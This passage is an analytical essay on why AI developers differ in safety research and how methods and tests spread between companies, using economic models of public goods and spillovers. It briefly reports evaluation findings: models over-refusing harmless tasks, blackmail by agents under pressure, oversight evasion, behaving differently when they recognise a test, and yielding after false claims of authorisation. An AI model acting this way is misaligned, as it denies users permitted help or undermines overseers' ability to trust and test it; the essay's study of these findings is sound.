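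*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models fared worst in a comparison of how leading models behave as autonomous agents. The comparison covers safety practice, not safety research. The weak results could just as easily come from small budgets or low priority as from the decision to release the weights.

### Olson's argument about the largest stake

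The economist Mancur Olson explained unequal contributions more generally in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), arguing that when a small group shares a public good, the member with the largest stake tends to pay most of the cost. Suppose any company's research reduces losses for all of them, and each company receives some fraction *s* of the total benefit. A company will pay for more research as long as *s* times the extra total benefit exceeds the extra cost. The company with the largest *s* therefore has reason to continue after the others would have stopped, and its additional research leaves them too little to gain from adding more.

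In the example below, each batch of research costs $10 million and prevents half as much loss as the one before. Company A bears 50 percent of the industry's losses, B 32 percent and C 18 percent. The figures are in millions of dollars.

| Batch | Total loss prevented | A's benefit | B's benefit | C's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 50 | 32 | 18 |
| Second | 50 | 25 | 16 | 9 |
| Third | 25 | 12.5 | 8 | 4.5 |
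| Fourth | 12.5 | 6.25 | 4 | 2.25 |

A pays for three batches of research because each is worth more to it than the $10 million cost. With those in place, neither B nor C would gain enough from a fourth to pay for it, so both contribute nothing. They are free-riding in the strict sense, because on its own B would have paid for two batches and C for one. Olson called this the exploitation of the great by the small. A fourth batch would save the companies a total of $12.5 million, more than it costs, but no single company gains enough to buy it.

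The theory correctly predicts that a few companies will do most of the research and that small developers such as Mistral will do little. It predicts poorly if a company's stake is measured only by its size. Meta and Alibaba are very large but publish little safety research, and xAI has a high valuation but has published none.

Size may be the wrong measure of a developer's stake in safety. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so an accident that led governments to restrict frontier models would threaten a smaller share of its business than of Anthropic's. The same argument could apply to Alibaba, which has a large retail business, but it is hard to apply to xAI. The stake could also include the founders' concern about catastrophe, since Olson's theory depends on how much each member values the good. But if we infer xAI's small stake only from its lack of safety research, the theory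 can explain any pattern. A fair test would measure the stake separately from the research, for instance by the share of a company's revenue from frontier models.

Olson also recognised that organisations often supply a shared good as a by-product of something that benefits them privately. Much safety research is produced this way. A company would develop RLHF to improve its chatbot even if it did not care about its competitors' accidents, and publishing interpretability research helps it recruit. The leading companies' large share of publications therefore does not show that they are sacrificing their own interests for the others. The example best fits research that brings no private benefit, such as expensive work on risks from models that do not exist yet.

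### How lower-ranked developers explain themselves

Few of the lower-ranked developers have explained their records. Mistral, which came last in the summer 2026 index, told the news agency AFP that the index's framework does not suit how Mistral develops models, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns*. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, replied that the institute had contacted Mistral many times but got no answer to its survey.

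Mistral has a point about some of the criteria, because it is an open-weight developer. One survey question is whether a developer can return a deployed model to an earlier version everywhere within 12 hours, which is impossible for copies on other people's computers. But the index counts research in the same way for open and closed developers, and Mistral could publish work on safeguards for downloadable models. The reviewers gave a different explanation, writing that Mistral's leadership "consistently downplays" the risks of frontier AI and sometimes dismisses them. If they are right, Mistral does little safety research mainly because it sees little need for it.

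Z.ai told the institute that it has an internal plan for keeping very advanced AI under control, but has not published it because the field is changing quickly and solutions remain uncertain. Some developers publish their plans even though they all face that uncertainty. The reviewers also criticised Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek for leaving the most serious risks to government guidance. A company that expects the state to decide what is safe has less reason to do its own safety research, although it could still do some to inform the state's decisions.

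Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in 2024 that open models are safer than closed ones because many people can examine them. On this view, a developer contributes to safety by releasing its models and letting outsiders find the problems, so it has less need for a large safety research group of its own. This approach depends on outsiders having the money and skill to do the work, and on the developer acting on what they find. In 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to release.

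xAI has offered the least. When journalists asked about the December 2025 edition of the index, the company answered "Legacy media lies", in what The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) described as an apparently automated reply. Google DeepMind said that it would keep improving safety and governance at the same pace as capabilities. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not immediately respond, and neither did Anthropic or OpenAI, so silence is not confined to companies with poor scores.

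### Whether differences in values last

Some critics argue that founders' values will matter less and less. Frontier models cost so much to train that a developer depends on investors and on the companies that supply its computing power, all of whom want a return. If a developer gives up too much profit for safety, these backers can move their money and chips to a less careful rival, and the developer will fall behind. Only companies that behave like profit-maximisers can then stay at the frontier, whatever their founders intended. On this view, legal structures offer limited protection because managers and investors can change them. For example, a large enough majority of shareholders can alter even Anthropic's trust arrangement.

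Recent changes in safety policies give this view some support. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. Google DeepMind committed in its first framework to pausing development or deployment in some circumstances. In the second it said only that it might, and in the third it dropped the commitment. Meta replaced an instruction to stop development at its highest risk level with one to continue with safeguards. Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), interpreted the findings as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had a durable replacement.

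These pledges concern safety practice, and a company that paused could lose its place at the frontier. Research is much cheaper and sometimes pays for itself, so companies could keep doing it under pressure that would make them break a pledge to pause. The critics accept this and expect companies to continue technical safety work that improves their products. If they are right, research with no commercial return should disappear.

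The differences between companies have persisted so far. Anthropic published almost three times as many safety papers in 2025 as in 2023, while xAI still had none. Anthropic also lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted military use of its model, which is hard to explain as simple profit-seeking. Both facts could still fit a long-term commercial strategy if a reputation for safety attracts enough staff and customers. Telling values from strategy would require watching the research topics that earn a company nothing. If Anthropic cut its work on model organisms when money was short but kept improving human feedback, the critics' explanation would be much more convincing.

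## How safety research passes between companies, and what holds it back

A developer that does little safety research may still use a lot of it. Companies describe how they trained a model in technical reports, and how they tested it in system cards (also called model cards). These documents often cite the work they draw on, so readers can use them to trace which methods have moved from one company to another and roughly how long that took.

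### Two training methods

RLHF, the method of training on human judgments, is older than today's chatbots. In June 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which clip was closer to the goal. A model learned to predict the answers, and its predictions became the reward for training the robot. The robot learned to do a backflip, a movement that is hard to specify in code, from about 900 comparisons.

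OpenAI applied RLHF to language models in 2019, and in early 2022 published a detailed account of using it to train InstructGPT to follow instructions. Anthropic and DeepMind described their own versions later that year, and Meta used RLHF for Llama 2 in July 2023. Mistral's January 2024 paper on its Mixtral model describes a variant by Stanford researchers that takes less compute and learns from the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) lists RLHF among the methods used to train the model to refuse clearly harmful requests.

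Meta adopted the method six years after the original 2017 paper but only about 16 months after InstructGPT. The 16-month gap is a better guide to how quickly companies copy each other, because in 2017 nobody had a language model good enough to make the method worth copying. By 2023, ChatGPT had also shown that people would pay for models trained this way.

Some of this knowledge spread when researchers changed companies. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021, so Anthropic did not have to learn RLHF from a paper. Jan Leike, another co-author, worked at DeepMind, then OpenAI, then Anthropic.

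Anthropic published Constitutional AI in December 2022. The method replaces much of the human judging with a model's own judgments, which Delaney and colleagues describe as evaluating outputs against a fixed "constitution" written by people. The model first answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against one of the constitution's principles, and rewrites it. Training on the rewritten answers gives a better starting model. A model then compares pairs of answers using the principles, and these comparisons replace human ones for judging harmfulness.

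In September 2023, Google researchers found that feedback from AI models produced summaries about as good as human feedback did. DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on its V3 model cites Anthropic's paper and describes using "the constitutional AI approach" on questions without checkable answers, with V3's own votes as the feedback. DeepSeek, which has no publications in the Future of Life Institute's count, was using a competitor's safety method two years after it appeared. But DeepSeek reported that the method improved performance in subjective evaluations, not that it reduced harmful answers. A safety method can spread because it improves the product, and the new user may have little interest in its original purpose.

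In December 2024, OpenAI described a related method called "deliberative alignment", which teaches a model the text of written safety rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers. It clearly resembles Constitutional AI but works differently, and the resemblance alone doesn't show that OpenAI took the idea from Anthropic.

### Tools for looking inside models and auditing them

Many neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a combination of many "features", only a few of which are active at once. A feature often matches something a person can name, such as a particular bridge or a bug in code.

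Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, who were not at a frontier developer, applied sparse autoencoders to language models in a paper of September 2023. Anthropic published similar work on a very small model in October. Google DeepMind had an improved version by April 2024, and in June OpenAI described a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features for GPT-4. DeepMind then released more than 400 trained autoencoders for its open-weight Gemma 2 models, so outside researchers did not have to train their own.

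In March 2025 DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders had done worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and said it would put less effort into researching them. Companies usually keep failures like this private, although a competitor about to start the same project would gain a lot from knowing about them.

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, open-source software that automates part of a safety audit. An auditor model invents users and tools, holds long conversations with the model under test, and tries to provoke bad behaviour. Another model then grades the transcripts. Anthropic in turn built Petri on Inspect, free testing software from the UK's AI Security Institute.

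Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) shows Meta using Anthropic's Petri software nine months after its release. Meta looked for conflicts and unclear boundaries among the principles it wants its model to follow, and turned them into about 1,400 scenarios. The model broke the rules in 21 of the 237 scenarios where two principles conflicted and one should clearly have prevailed, but in only 2 of the 299 that tested the boundary of a single principle. When it broke the rules, it most often defended the right answer at first and gave way later, typically after the simulated user claimed an authorisation that did not exist. Anthropic could not have provided this finding with the software, because it depends on Meta's own principles and model.

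| Method | First published | Documented use elsewhere | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF for following instructions | OpenAI, early 2022 | Meta, July 2023 | About 16 months |
| Constitutional AI | Anthropic, December 2022 | DeepSeek, December 2024 | 24 months |
| Sparse autoencoders | Cunningham and colleagues, September 2023; Anthropic, October 2023 | Google DeepMind, April 2024; OpenAI, June 2024 | 6 to 9 months |
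| Petri | Anthropic, October 2025 | Meta, July 2026 | 9 months |

These gaps are upper limits, since a company may use a method for months before saying so publicly. They also come only from methods that did spread. A fair estimate of how well research spreads between companies would also need a list of useful safety methods that competitors ignored, which nobody has.

### What Meta and xAI borrow

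Meta's report is the clearest record of a lower-ranked developer using other organisations' research. The table lists some of the outside tests in the report, with scores for Muse Spark 1.1 and its predecessor where Meta gives both.

| Test | Main source | What it measures | Muse Spark 1.0 | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Misalignment | Anthropic | Harmful acts, such as blackmail, by an agent under pressure (lower is safer) | 47.7 | 1.1 |
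| Stealth | Google DeepMind | Ability to evade oversight | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Situational awareness | Google DeepMind | Ability to work out and use facts about its own situation | 29.3 | 55.1 |
| MASK | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | Honesty under pressure to lie (higher is safer) | 89.1 | 95.7 |
| StrongREJECT | University of California, Berkeley | Success of jailbreaks (lower is safer) | 25.2 | 0.5 |
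| AgentDojo | ETH Zurich | Success of instructions hidden in an agent's data (lower is safer) | 11.9 | 0.7 |

The Center for AI Safety is a nonprofit, and Scale AI sells training data and testing to AI companies. The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New Multimodal AI Model* (2026) reports that Meta had also tested the earlier model on PropensityBench, which Scale AI developed with academics.

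The most striking result, the fall from 47.7 to 1.1 on Anthropic's test, may mean that Meta fixed a serious problem after a competitor's test exposed it, which would be a good example of a spillover. But the test's scenarios have been public since June 2025, and a model can learn to recognise them. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, found that the earlier model recognised it was being evaluated more often than any other model Apollo had examined. Meta's follow-up found that this had affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, mainly outside ones with public materials. Free tests therefore tend to lose value as more developers use them.

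xAI has documented its testing for a much shorter time. It launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, and dated its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) 20 August. The Grok 4.6 card, published a year later, is far more detailed. It has about 21 tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards. Nine come from outside xAI, nine are internal, and three mix the two. The outside tests include WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which asks a model to solve problems that arise in virus laboratories. Microsoft researchers devised one of the jailbreaking techniques. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and has advised xAI, is a co-author of WMDP, VCT and MASK, so xAI may have learned of these tests from him as well as from the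 papers.

Unlike Meta, xAI took none of its tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. It did copy scores from Anthropic's and OpenAI's system cards. Those companies had run their own models on a hacking test with safeguards off, which xAI could not have done itself.

xAI's omissions matter more. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, treats loss of control as one of two main types of risk. The August card has no section on it, although it does test for dishonesty and sycophancy. xAI also reports three tests of how well the model can help with AI research and engineering, but presents them as evidence of usefulness, whereas Meta measures the acceleration of AI development as part of its assessment of loss of control. The leading developers have published several free tests for scheming and sabotage, so a lack of methods does not explain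 the gap.

Meta and xAI both have newer models than these documents cover. Artificial Analysis' page of performance data, *Muse Spark 1.3*, lists Muse Wonder as a later Meta release. Deutscher (2026) reports in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* that xAI's parent company launched Grok 4.7 in September.

### DeepSeek and Mistral

DeepSeek and Mistral have published much less about their safety work. The Future of Life Institute found no published safety framework at DeepSeek, and its reviewers urged Mistral to publish a full one. DeepSeek did add a safety evaluation to the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025. It used six public tests, including a set of attacks that Anthropic released in 2022 after collecting them from people trying to make its models misbehave.

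Mistral's 2023 paper on its first model credits Meta's Llama 2 for the idea of enforcing safety through a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Such a prompt takes almost no effort to add, and a user who downloads the model can delete it. Both examples are small and fairly old. They show that the two companies have used other developers' safety work, but not how much the companies depend on it today.

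### Testing a competitor's model

Anthropic and OpenAI tried a more direct exchange in 2025. In June and early July, each ran its own safety tests on models the other had released, and both published their results on 27 August. Each switched off some of its outer safeguards for the other so the tests would show how the models themselves behaved.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with misuse, including requests about drugs and weapons. Models from both companies were sometimes sycophantic, with o3 the main exception. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 rarely invented facts, but declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in one set of tests. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes. The Claude models were good at following a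 developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but weaker than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks.

A company tests for the problems it already worries about, so a competitor's tests may find others. It is hard to tell how many of the weaknesses found this way were new to the developer. The clearest lasting product is a tool called Petri. Anthropic had adapted its automated auditor to compare its own models with OpenAI's, and it released Petri six weeks later.

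Anthropic called the exercise a pilot, but neither company's report committed to a second round. The comparisons Meta and xAI published in 2026 were one-sided. Meta ran many of its tests on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using paid access that any customer can buy. It had to leave out Claude's results on several biology and chemistry tests because the model refused too many questions. Outsiders also cannot examine the internals of a closed model, which rules out interpretability work, and OpenAI does not show customers the full reasoning of its models.

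Even ordinary access to a competitor's models depends on that competitor's goodwill. In August 2025 *Wired* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI had broken terms that forbid using Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations. A developer with a worse relationship with Anthropic has no such assurance. Closer cooperation between developers could also raise antitrust questions.

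### What companies keep back

Commercial advantage is the best-documented reason for withholding research. OpenAI described InstructGPT's training in detail in 2022. A year later, its GPT-4 report confirmed that OpenAI had used RLHF but gave no details of the training method or data, citing both competition and safety. Competitors were left without the implementation details, which account for much of the difficulty in machine learning.

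Google DeepMind has also become more cautious about publishing. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers had to persuade several people before they could publish. Former staff said the company was especially reluctant to release work that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. Six months is a long delay in this field, about as long as DeepMind took to publish an improved sparse autoencoder after Anthropic's first paper on them.

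Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work was unpublished and that it should release more. He did not say why OpenAI hadn't published it. Much of it probably went unpublished for lack of time, since a researcher who has fixed a problem in one model may have to start on the next immediately.

The self-driving car industry has had the same difficulty. Hauke Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed employees of self-driving car companies for *My Precious Crash Data* (2025) and found that the companies keep crash data private partly because they see safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. Customers can see a crash and choose a safer car. If buyers of AI models begin to compare safety in the same way, developers will have more reason to do safety research but less reason to share it.

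Companies have a stronger case for keeping safety research secret when publishing it would help attackers. Meta summarises how often its model refuses dangerous questions about biology and chemistry, but withholds a full description of its safeguards because publishing the details would weaken them. xAI keeps several of its tests internal. A private test is less likely to leak into training data, so its scores stay meaningful for longer, but no other developer can run it. Companies could share safeguard details and tests with each other without publishing them, for example through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

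### What a published method costs to use

The cost of running a safety method can keep other companies from adopting it, even when the research is free to read. In early 2025 Anthropic published constitutional classifiers, filters that check users' messages and the model's replies and block dangerous exchanges. In automated tests they cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, but they also raised the computing cost of running the model by 23.7 percent. A developer that spends $1 billion a year running its models would pay another $237 million, far more than it would cost to read the paper and repeat the research. Anthropic has since published a much cheaper version, which probably did more for adoption than further evidence that the filters work would have done.

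Safeguards can also make a model less useful. Meta's report includes results on AgentHarm, a test by the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute that asks agents to carry out harmful tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 carried out none of them, but it also refused 37.5 percent of a matching set of harmless tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 5.7 percent of the harmless tasks but carried out 20.4 percent of the harmful ones. Choosing between these results is a commercial decision that a developer can't settle with published research.

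Gemini's scores also show that producing safety research is different from applying it. Google DeepMind has published more than four times as many safety papers as Meta, by the Future of Life Institute's count. Yet in Meta's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. It scored 52.6 to Muse Spark's 1.1 on Agentic Misalignment, where lower is better, and 40.5 to 95.7 on MASK, where higher is better. The comparison favours Meta, which chose the tests and knew them when it prepared its own model, but the gap is still too large to ignore.

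### Needing researchers to use research

Even a developer willing to pay must be able to understand what it is adopting. The economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal made this point about companies in general in 1989 and named it in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990). A company's own research, they argued, produces new knowledge and also teaches its staff enough to recognise, understand and apply knowledge from elsewhere. Their model is short:

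*z* = *M* + *γ*(*θR* + *T*)

Here *z* is the knowledge a company gains, *M* is its own research, *R* is its competitors' research, and *θ* is the share of *R* that becomes available to others. *T* is knowledge from outside the industry, such as university work. *γ* is the company's absorptive capacity, a number between 0 and 1 that rises with *M*. A company that does no research has a *γ* close to zero, so it gains almost nothing however much its competitors publish.

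Suppose 100 units of outside safety research are publicly available. A developer that does 20 units of its own and can absorb 60 percent of the outside research gains 80 units in total. A developer that does one unit and can absorb 5 percent gains 6. Outside research accounts for 55 of the 74 units that separate them.

To test the idea, Cohen and Levinthal combined spending figures for 1,719 business units of American manufacturers with a survey of research managers. Companies tended to spend more on their own research where the relevant outside knowledge was harder to learn, as the model predicts if companies do research partly to learn from others. The data are from the 1970s and early 1980s, and Cohen and Levinthal inferred absorptive capacity from spending instead of observing it.

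AI safety research often comes with working code, which reduces the skill needed to reuse it. Almost any frontier developer can download WMDP and run it in an afternoon, but adapting a sparse autoencoder to a new model and deciding whether its features mean anything takes specialists. Petri is in between, because the software is free but Meta needed people who could write good scenarios and check whether the failures were real. A developer with almost no safety research is therefore likely to borrow tests first and interpretability last, and xAI's model card fits that pattern.

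Running a test is also easier than interpreting its results. Two developers got similar scores on the same borrowed tests but reached very different conclusions. xAI's Grok 4.6 scored 90.0 percent on the biology part of WMDP and 67.4 percent on VCT, while Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored 89.0 and 52.0 percent. xAI concluded that its model was below its safety thresholds and would give limited help to someone already trained, whereas Meta concluded that without safeguards its model reached the "high risk" level for biology and chemistry. The companies define their thresholds differently, may have run the tests differently, and used other evidence too, such as Meta's consultations with biosecurity specialists. Even so, neither company could tell from these tests which conclusion was right.

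GPT-5.5 scored 90.4 percent on WMDP's biology questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89.5 percent, so the 2024 test now barely separates the leading models. Designing a harder test requires people who know what this one misses, and a developer without them has to wait for someone else to design it.

xAI's record is a reminder not to infer a lack of skill from a lack of papers. It has no publications in the institute's count, but its staff found a flaw in how MASK is graded, which counted obvious role-play as lying, and corrected it for their own use. That takes some absorptive capacity. xAI also gave outside evaluators an unrestricted version of Grok 4.6 to check its cyber results. Hiring evaluators can replace some in-house skill, although the developer still needs staff who can decide what to ask them and what to change when the results are bad.

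## When relying on others lowers the total amount of research

A developer that can use its competitors' research has less reason to pay for its own, so sharing may reduce the industry's total research. Each company may still be safer than it would be working alone. Economists study this problem with small models in which every company has a stake in safety and a cost of doing research. The models leave out most of what is particular to AI, but they help identify what determines whether a lower total is harmful.

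### Two companies that share their research

Suppose Company A gains 10·ln(*R*) from having *R* units of safety research to use, where ln is the natural logarithm. Company B gains only 4·ln(*R*) because it has less to lose from an accident. Each unit of research costs 1. An extra unit is worth about 10/*R* to A and 4/*R* to B, so its value falls as *R* grows. A company keeps paying for research until the next unit would be worth less than it costs.

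If neither company can use the other's work, A stops at 10 units and B at 4, for a total of 14. If both publish everything, each can use the combined total. A still wants 10 units. With those available, another unit is worth only 0.4 to B, so B does no research. The total falls from 14 to 10, entirely through crowding out, because B would have done 4 units if A had kept its work private. But B can now use 10 units instead of 4 without spending anything on research.

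If the companies decided together, they would count the benefit to both, so a unit would be worth 14/*R* to the pair and they would buy 14 units. In the table, "protection" means the amount of research a company can use, whoever did it.

| | Total research | A's protection | B's protection | Combined gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 14 | 10 | 4 | 14.6 |
| Sharing, each decides alone | 10 | 10 | 10 | 22.2 |
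| Sharing, both decide together | 14 | 14 | 14 | 22.9 |

Sharing is worth 7.7 to the pair even though B stops contributing, and full cooperation from B would add only another 0.7. If A stopped publishing to punish B for free-riding, the pair would lose about eleven times as much as they lose from the free-riding.

This comparison depends on the number of companies. With ten companies that each gain 10·ln(*R*), the total under sharing is still 10 units, because each company stops wanting more at that point. The best total is 100. Sharing then adds 90 to their combined gain, and deciding together would add another 140. Free-riding does little harm between two companies with very different stakes, but a lot among many similar ones.

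Sharing is also rarely complete. Suppose 20 percent of each company's research reaches the other. B does only enough research to bring its total to 4 units, so it does about 2.1 units itself while A does 9.6. At 40 percent, B receives 4 units from A's 10 and stops doing its own research. Spillover of up to 40 percent therefore saves B money but leaves its protection at 4 units. B becomes safer only when more than 40 percent gets through. A real company in B's position would probably not cut its research to zero, since it would need some absorptive capacity to use A's results.

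### Making the smaller company contribute

Suppose a rule requires B to do 3 units of research. A then needs only 7 to reach the total of 10 it wants, so it cuts its own research to 7 and the total stays at 10. The rule shifts the cost of 3 units from A to B without making either company safer. It would raise the total only if it required B to do more than the 10 units A was doing voluntarily.

In the best-known result of this kind, *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) showed that a small redistribution of wealth among people who contribute to a public good leaves total contributions unchanged. Those who receive money contribute more, and those who lose it contribute less by the same amount. *Twenty surprising years of BBV* (Andreoni and Kanbur, 2007) lists the related result that if a government taxes contributors a fixed sum and spends it on the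 public good, they reduce their own contributions by that sum.

The 1986 result does not quite cover the rule on B, because B was not contributing. *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* (Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, 2020) stresses that the total can change once a redistribution involves a non-contributor. When B pays for 3 units, A is 3 richer and might spend some of that money on extra research. A doesn't do so in the example because its benefit from research does not depend on its wealth. *Public Goods*, lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, shows that contributors fully offset outside provision under this assumption too. The assumption suits a large developer that can already raise money for anything worth funding. A start-up short of cash might spend part of the saving on safety, which would raise the total.

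The offset also shrinks if A gets something from its own research that B's research cannot replace. Interpretability papers, for example, help a developer recruit only if its own staff wrote them. Suppose A gains an additional 2·ln of its own research. Without the rule, it now does 12 units and B does none. When the rule compels B to do 3, A chooses the amount *r* at which the next unit is worth exactly what it costs:

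10/(*r* + 3) + 2/*r* = 1

A now does about 9.6 units of research, which brings the total to about 12.6. A cuts its research by 2.4 units in response to B's 3, so crowding out cancels about four-fifths of what the rule adds.

Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, modeled this kind of case for charity, where donors may give partly for the pleasure of giving. To test it in a laboratory, Andreoni (1993), in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, taxed participants and put the money into a shared fund to which they could also contribute voluntarily. Participants cut their own contributions by less than the tax, although the standard theory predicts that they would cut them by the full amount. He took this as evidence that people get some private benefit from contributing. Most later laboratory studies have also found partial crowding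 out.

Recruits, reputation and better products could motivate companies in the way that the pleasure of giving motivates donors. If so, crowding out should be weakest in research that helps the company that does it, such as improvements to RLHF, and strongest in research whose only benefit is a lower risk for everyone. Rules that compel contributions may still compare well with the alternatives. Using a related model, Jacobsen, LaRiviere and Price (2017) found that minimum standards are often more efficient than uniform subsidies when people value the public good differently.

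### When the companies also compete for customers

So far, we have assumed that A loses nothing when B becomes safer. In a real market, having fewer accidents lowers B's costs and can help it take customers from A. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, modelled two firms that compete in this way while learning from each other's research. Their model is about ordinary production costs, but a cost reduction can also be read as a reduction in what a firm expects to pay for accidents, as long as the firm actually pays for them.

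The price that customers will pay is *a* − *bQ*, where *Q* is the total amount the two firms sell. Each firm's cost per unit sold is

*A* − *x*ᵢ − *βx*ⱼ

Here *A* is the cost before any research (it no longer stands for a company), *x*ᵢ is the firm's own research and *x*ⱼ is its competitor's. The spillover *β* is the share of each firm's research that reaches the other, from 0 to 1. Research costs *γx*²/2, so each extra unit is more expensive than the last. The firms first choose how much research to do, then how much to sell.

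Working backwards from the second step, each firm sells

*q*ᵢ = [(*a* − *A*) + (2 − *β*)*x*ᵢ + (2*β* − 1)*x*ⱼ] / 3*b*

The term (2*β* − 1) combines two opposite effects of a competitor's research. The research lowers the firm's costs through the spillover, but it also lowers the competitor's costs, which makes the competitor harder to beat. The research hurts the firm when *β* is below 0.5, because the second effect is larger, and helps it when *β* is above 0.5.

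Firms that choose their research separately each do

*x* = (*a* − *A*)(2 − *β*) / [4.5*bγ* − (2 − *β*)(1 + *β*)]

Firms that choose it jointly, while still competing for customers, each do

*x* = (*a* − *A*)(1 + *β*) / [4.5*bγ* − (1 + *β*)²]

The formulas give these amounts for each firm when *a* − *A* = 10, *b* = 1 and *γ* = 2. Protection is the firm's own research plus the part of its competitor's research that reaches it.

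| Spillover *β* | Research, chosen separately | Protection | Research, chosen jointly | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2.22 | 3.33 | 2.22 | 3.33 |
| 1 | 1.43 | 2.86 | 4.00 | 8.00 |

When the firms choose separately how much research to do, each does half as much under complete spillover as under none. Each firm's protection stays at 2.86 because the research it gains from its competitor exactly replaces the research it stops doing. Its research spending falls from 8.2 to 2.0, so complete spillover makes both firms richer but no safer. Protection is highest when about half of the research spills over, because each firm then learns a good deal from the other and still has a competitive reason to do its own research.

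Joint decisions raise research only when *β* is above 0.5. In the table's complete-spillover case, each firm does 4 units instead of 1.43, and its protection almost triples. Profits rise from 16.3 to 20 per firm, so the firms would have reason to cooperate without a subsidy. With no spillover, cooperation cuts each firm's research from 2.86 to 1.25. Part of the reward for research is then customers won from the other firm, which is worth nothing to two firms that add their profits together. Profits still rise, from 10.2 to 12.5, so the firms would gain by agreeing to do less research.

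It therefore matters whether safety research spills over by more or less than half. In an erratum, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) expect spillovers to be higher for basic research than for the development of a specific product, and higher among firms that have agreed to cooperate. For AI, this suggests that joint work would add most in areas such as interpretability, where a finding about one model may hold for others, and least in tuning one company's filters to its own product. Nobody has measured *β* for any kind of AI safety research, but it is probably high for free testing tools with published code and low for training methods whose details a company withholds.

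### Total effort, best effort and weakest link

Both models assume that one company's research adds to another's. The economist Hal Varian compared this case with two others in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), a paper about the people who keep computer systems running. He illustrated the three cases with a city defended by walls. The city's defence may depend on the total effort of the builders, on the lowest point of the wall, or, if there are several walls, on the highest one. Varian took these cases from Jack Hirshleifer, who compared voluntary contributions under each in 1983.

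A collection of tests for dangerous capabilities grows with developers' total effort, since each group can add tests that the others lack. A reliable method for detecting deception would depend more on the best single effort than on the total, because once a good method exists, worse ones add little. Protection against misuse often depends on the developer with the weakest safeguards.

Suppose again that A gains 10·ln(x) and B gains 4·ln(x), where x is now the total, the best or the lowest effort, depending on the case. The last column shows what happens if a rule requires B to do 7 units.

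| Outcome follows | Each decides alone | Protection | Best joint plan | Protection when B must do 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | A does 10, B does 0 | 10 | 14 in total | 10 (A cuts to 3) |
| Best effort | A does 10, B does 0 | 10 | 14 by one company | 7 (A stops) |
| Weakest link | Each does 4 | 4 | 7 each | 7 (A rises to 7) |

The same rule has no effect on protection in the total-effort case, lowers it in the best-effort case and raises it in the weakest-link case. The best-effort result is the most surprising. If B already does 7 units of research, A can use B's method without doing any research itself and gain 19.5. To develop a better method, A would have to do all 10 units itself, which would reduce its net gain to 13.0. A therefore stops its own research, and both companies use B's inferior method.

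Something similar can happen without any rule. Varian writes that only the company with the most to gain for its money will contribute in the best-effort case. But if B is already doing 4 units, A gains 13.9 by relying on B, more than the 13.0 it would gain by doing its own research. It is therefore also stable for B to do a mediocre job and A to do nothing. This could be a problem for safety tests, because a free test that is just good enough may discourage the company best able to build a better one.

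In the weakest-link case, A gains nothing by doing more than B, so it does only as much as B. Any level of effort up to 4 is stable if both companies match it, and Varian expects them to settle on the highest because both prefer it. Neither is free-riding, because neither can substitute the other's effort for its own. A rule that makes B do more also gives A a reason to do more. Safety practice resembles the weakest-link case where misuse is concerned, so the economic case for binding rules is stronger for safety practice than for safety research.

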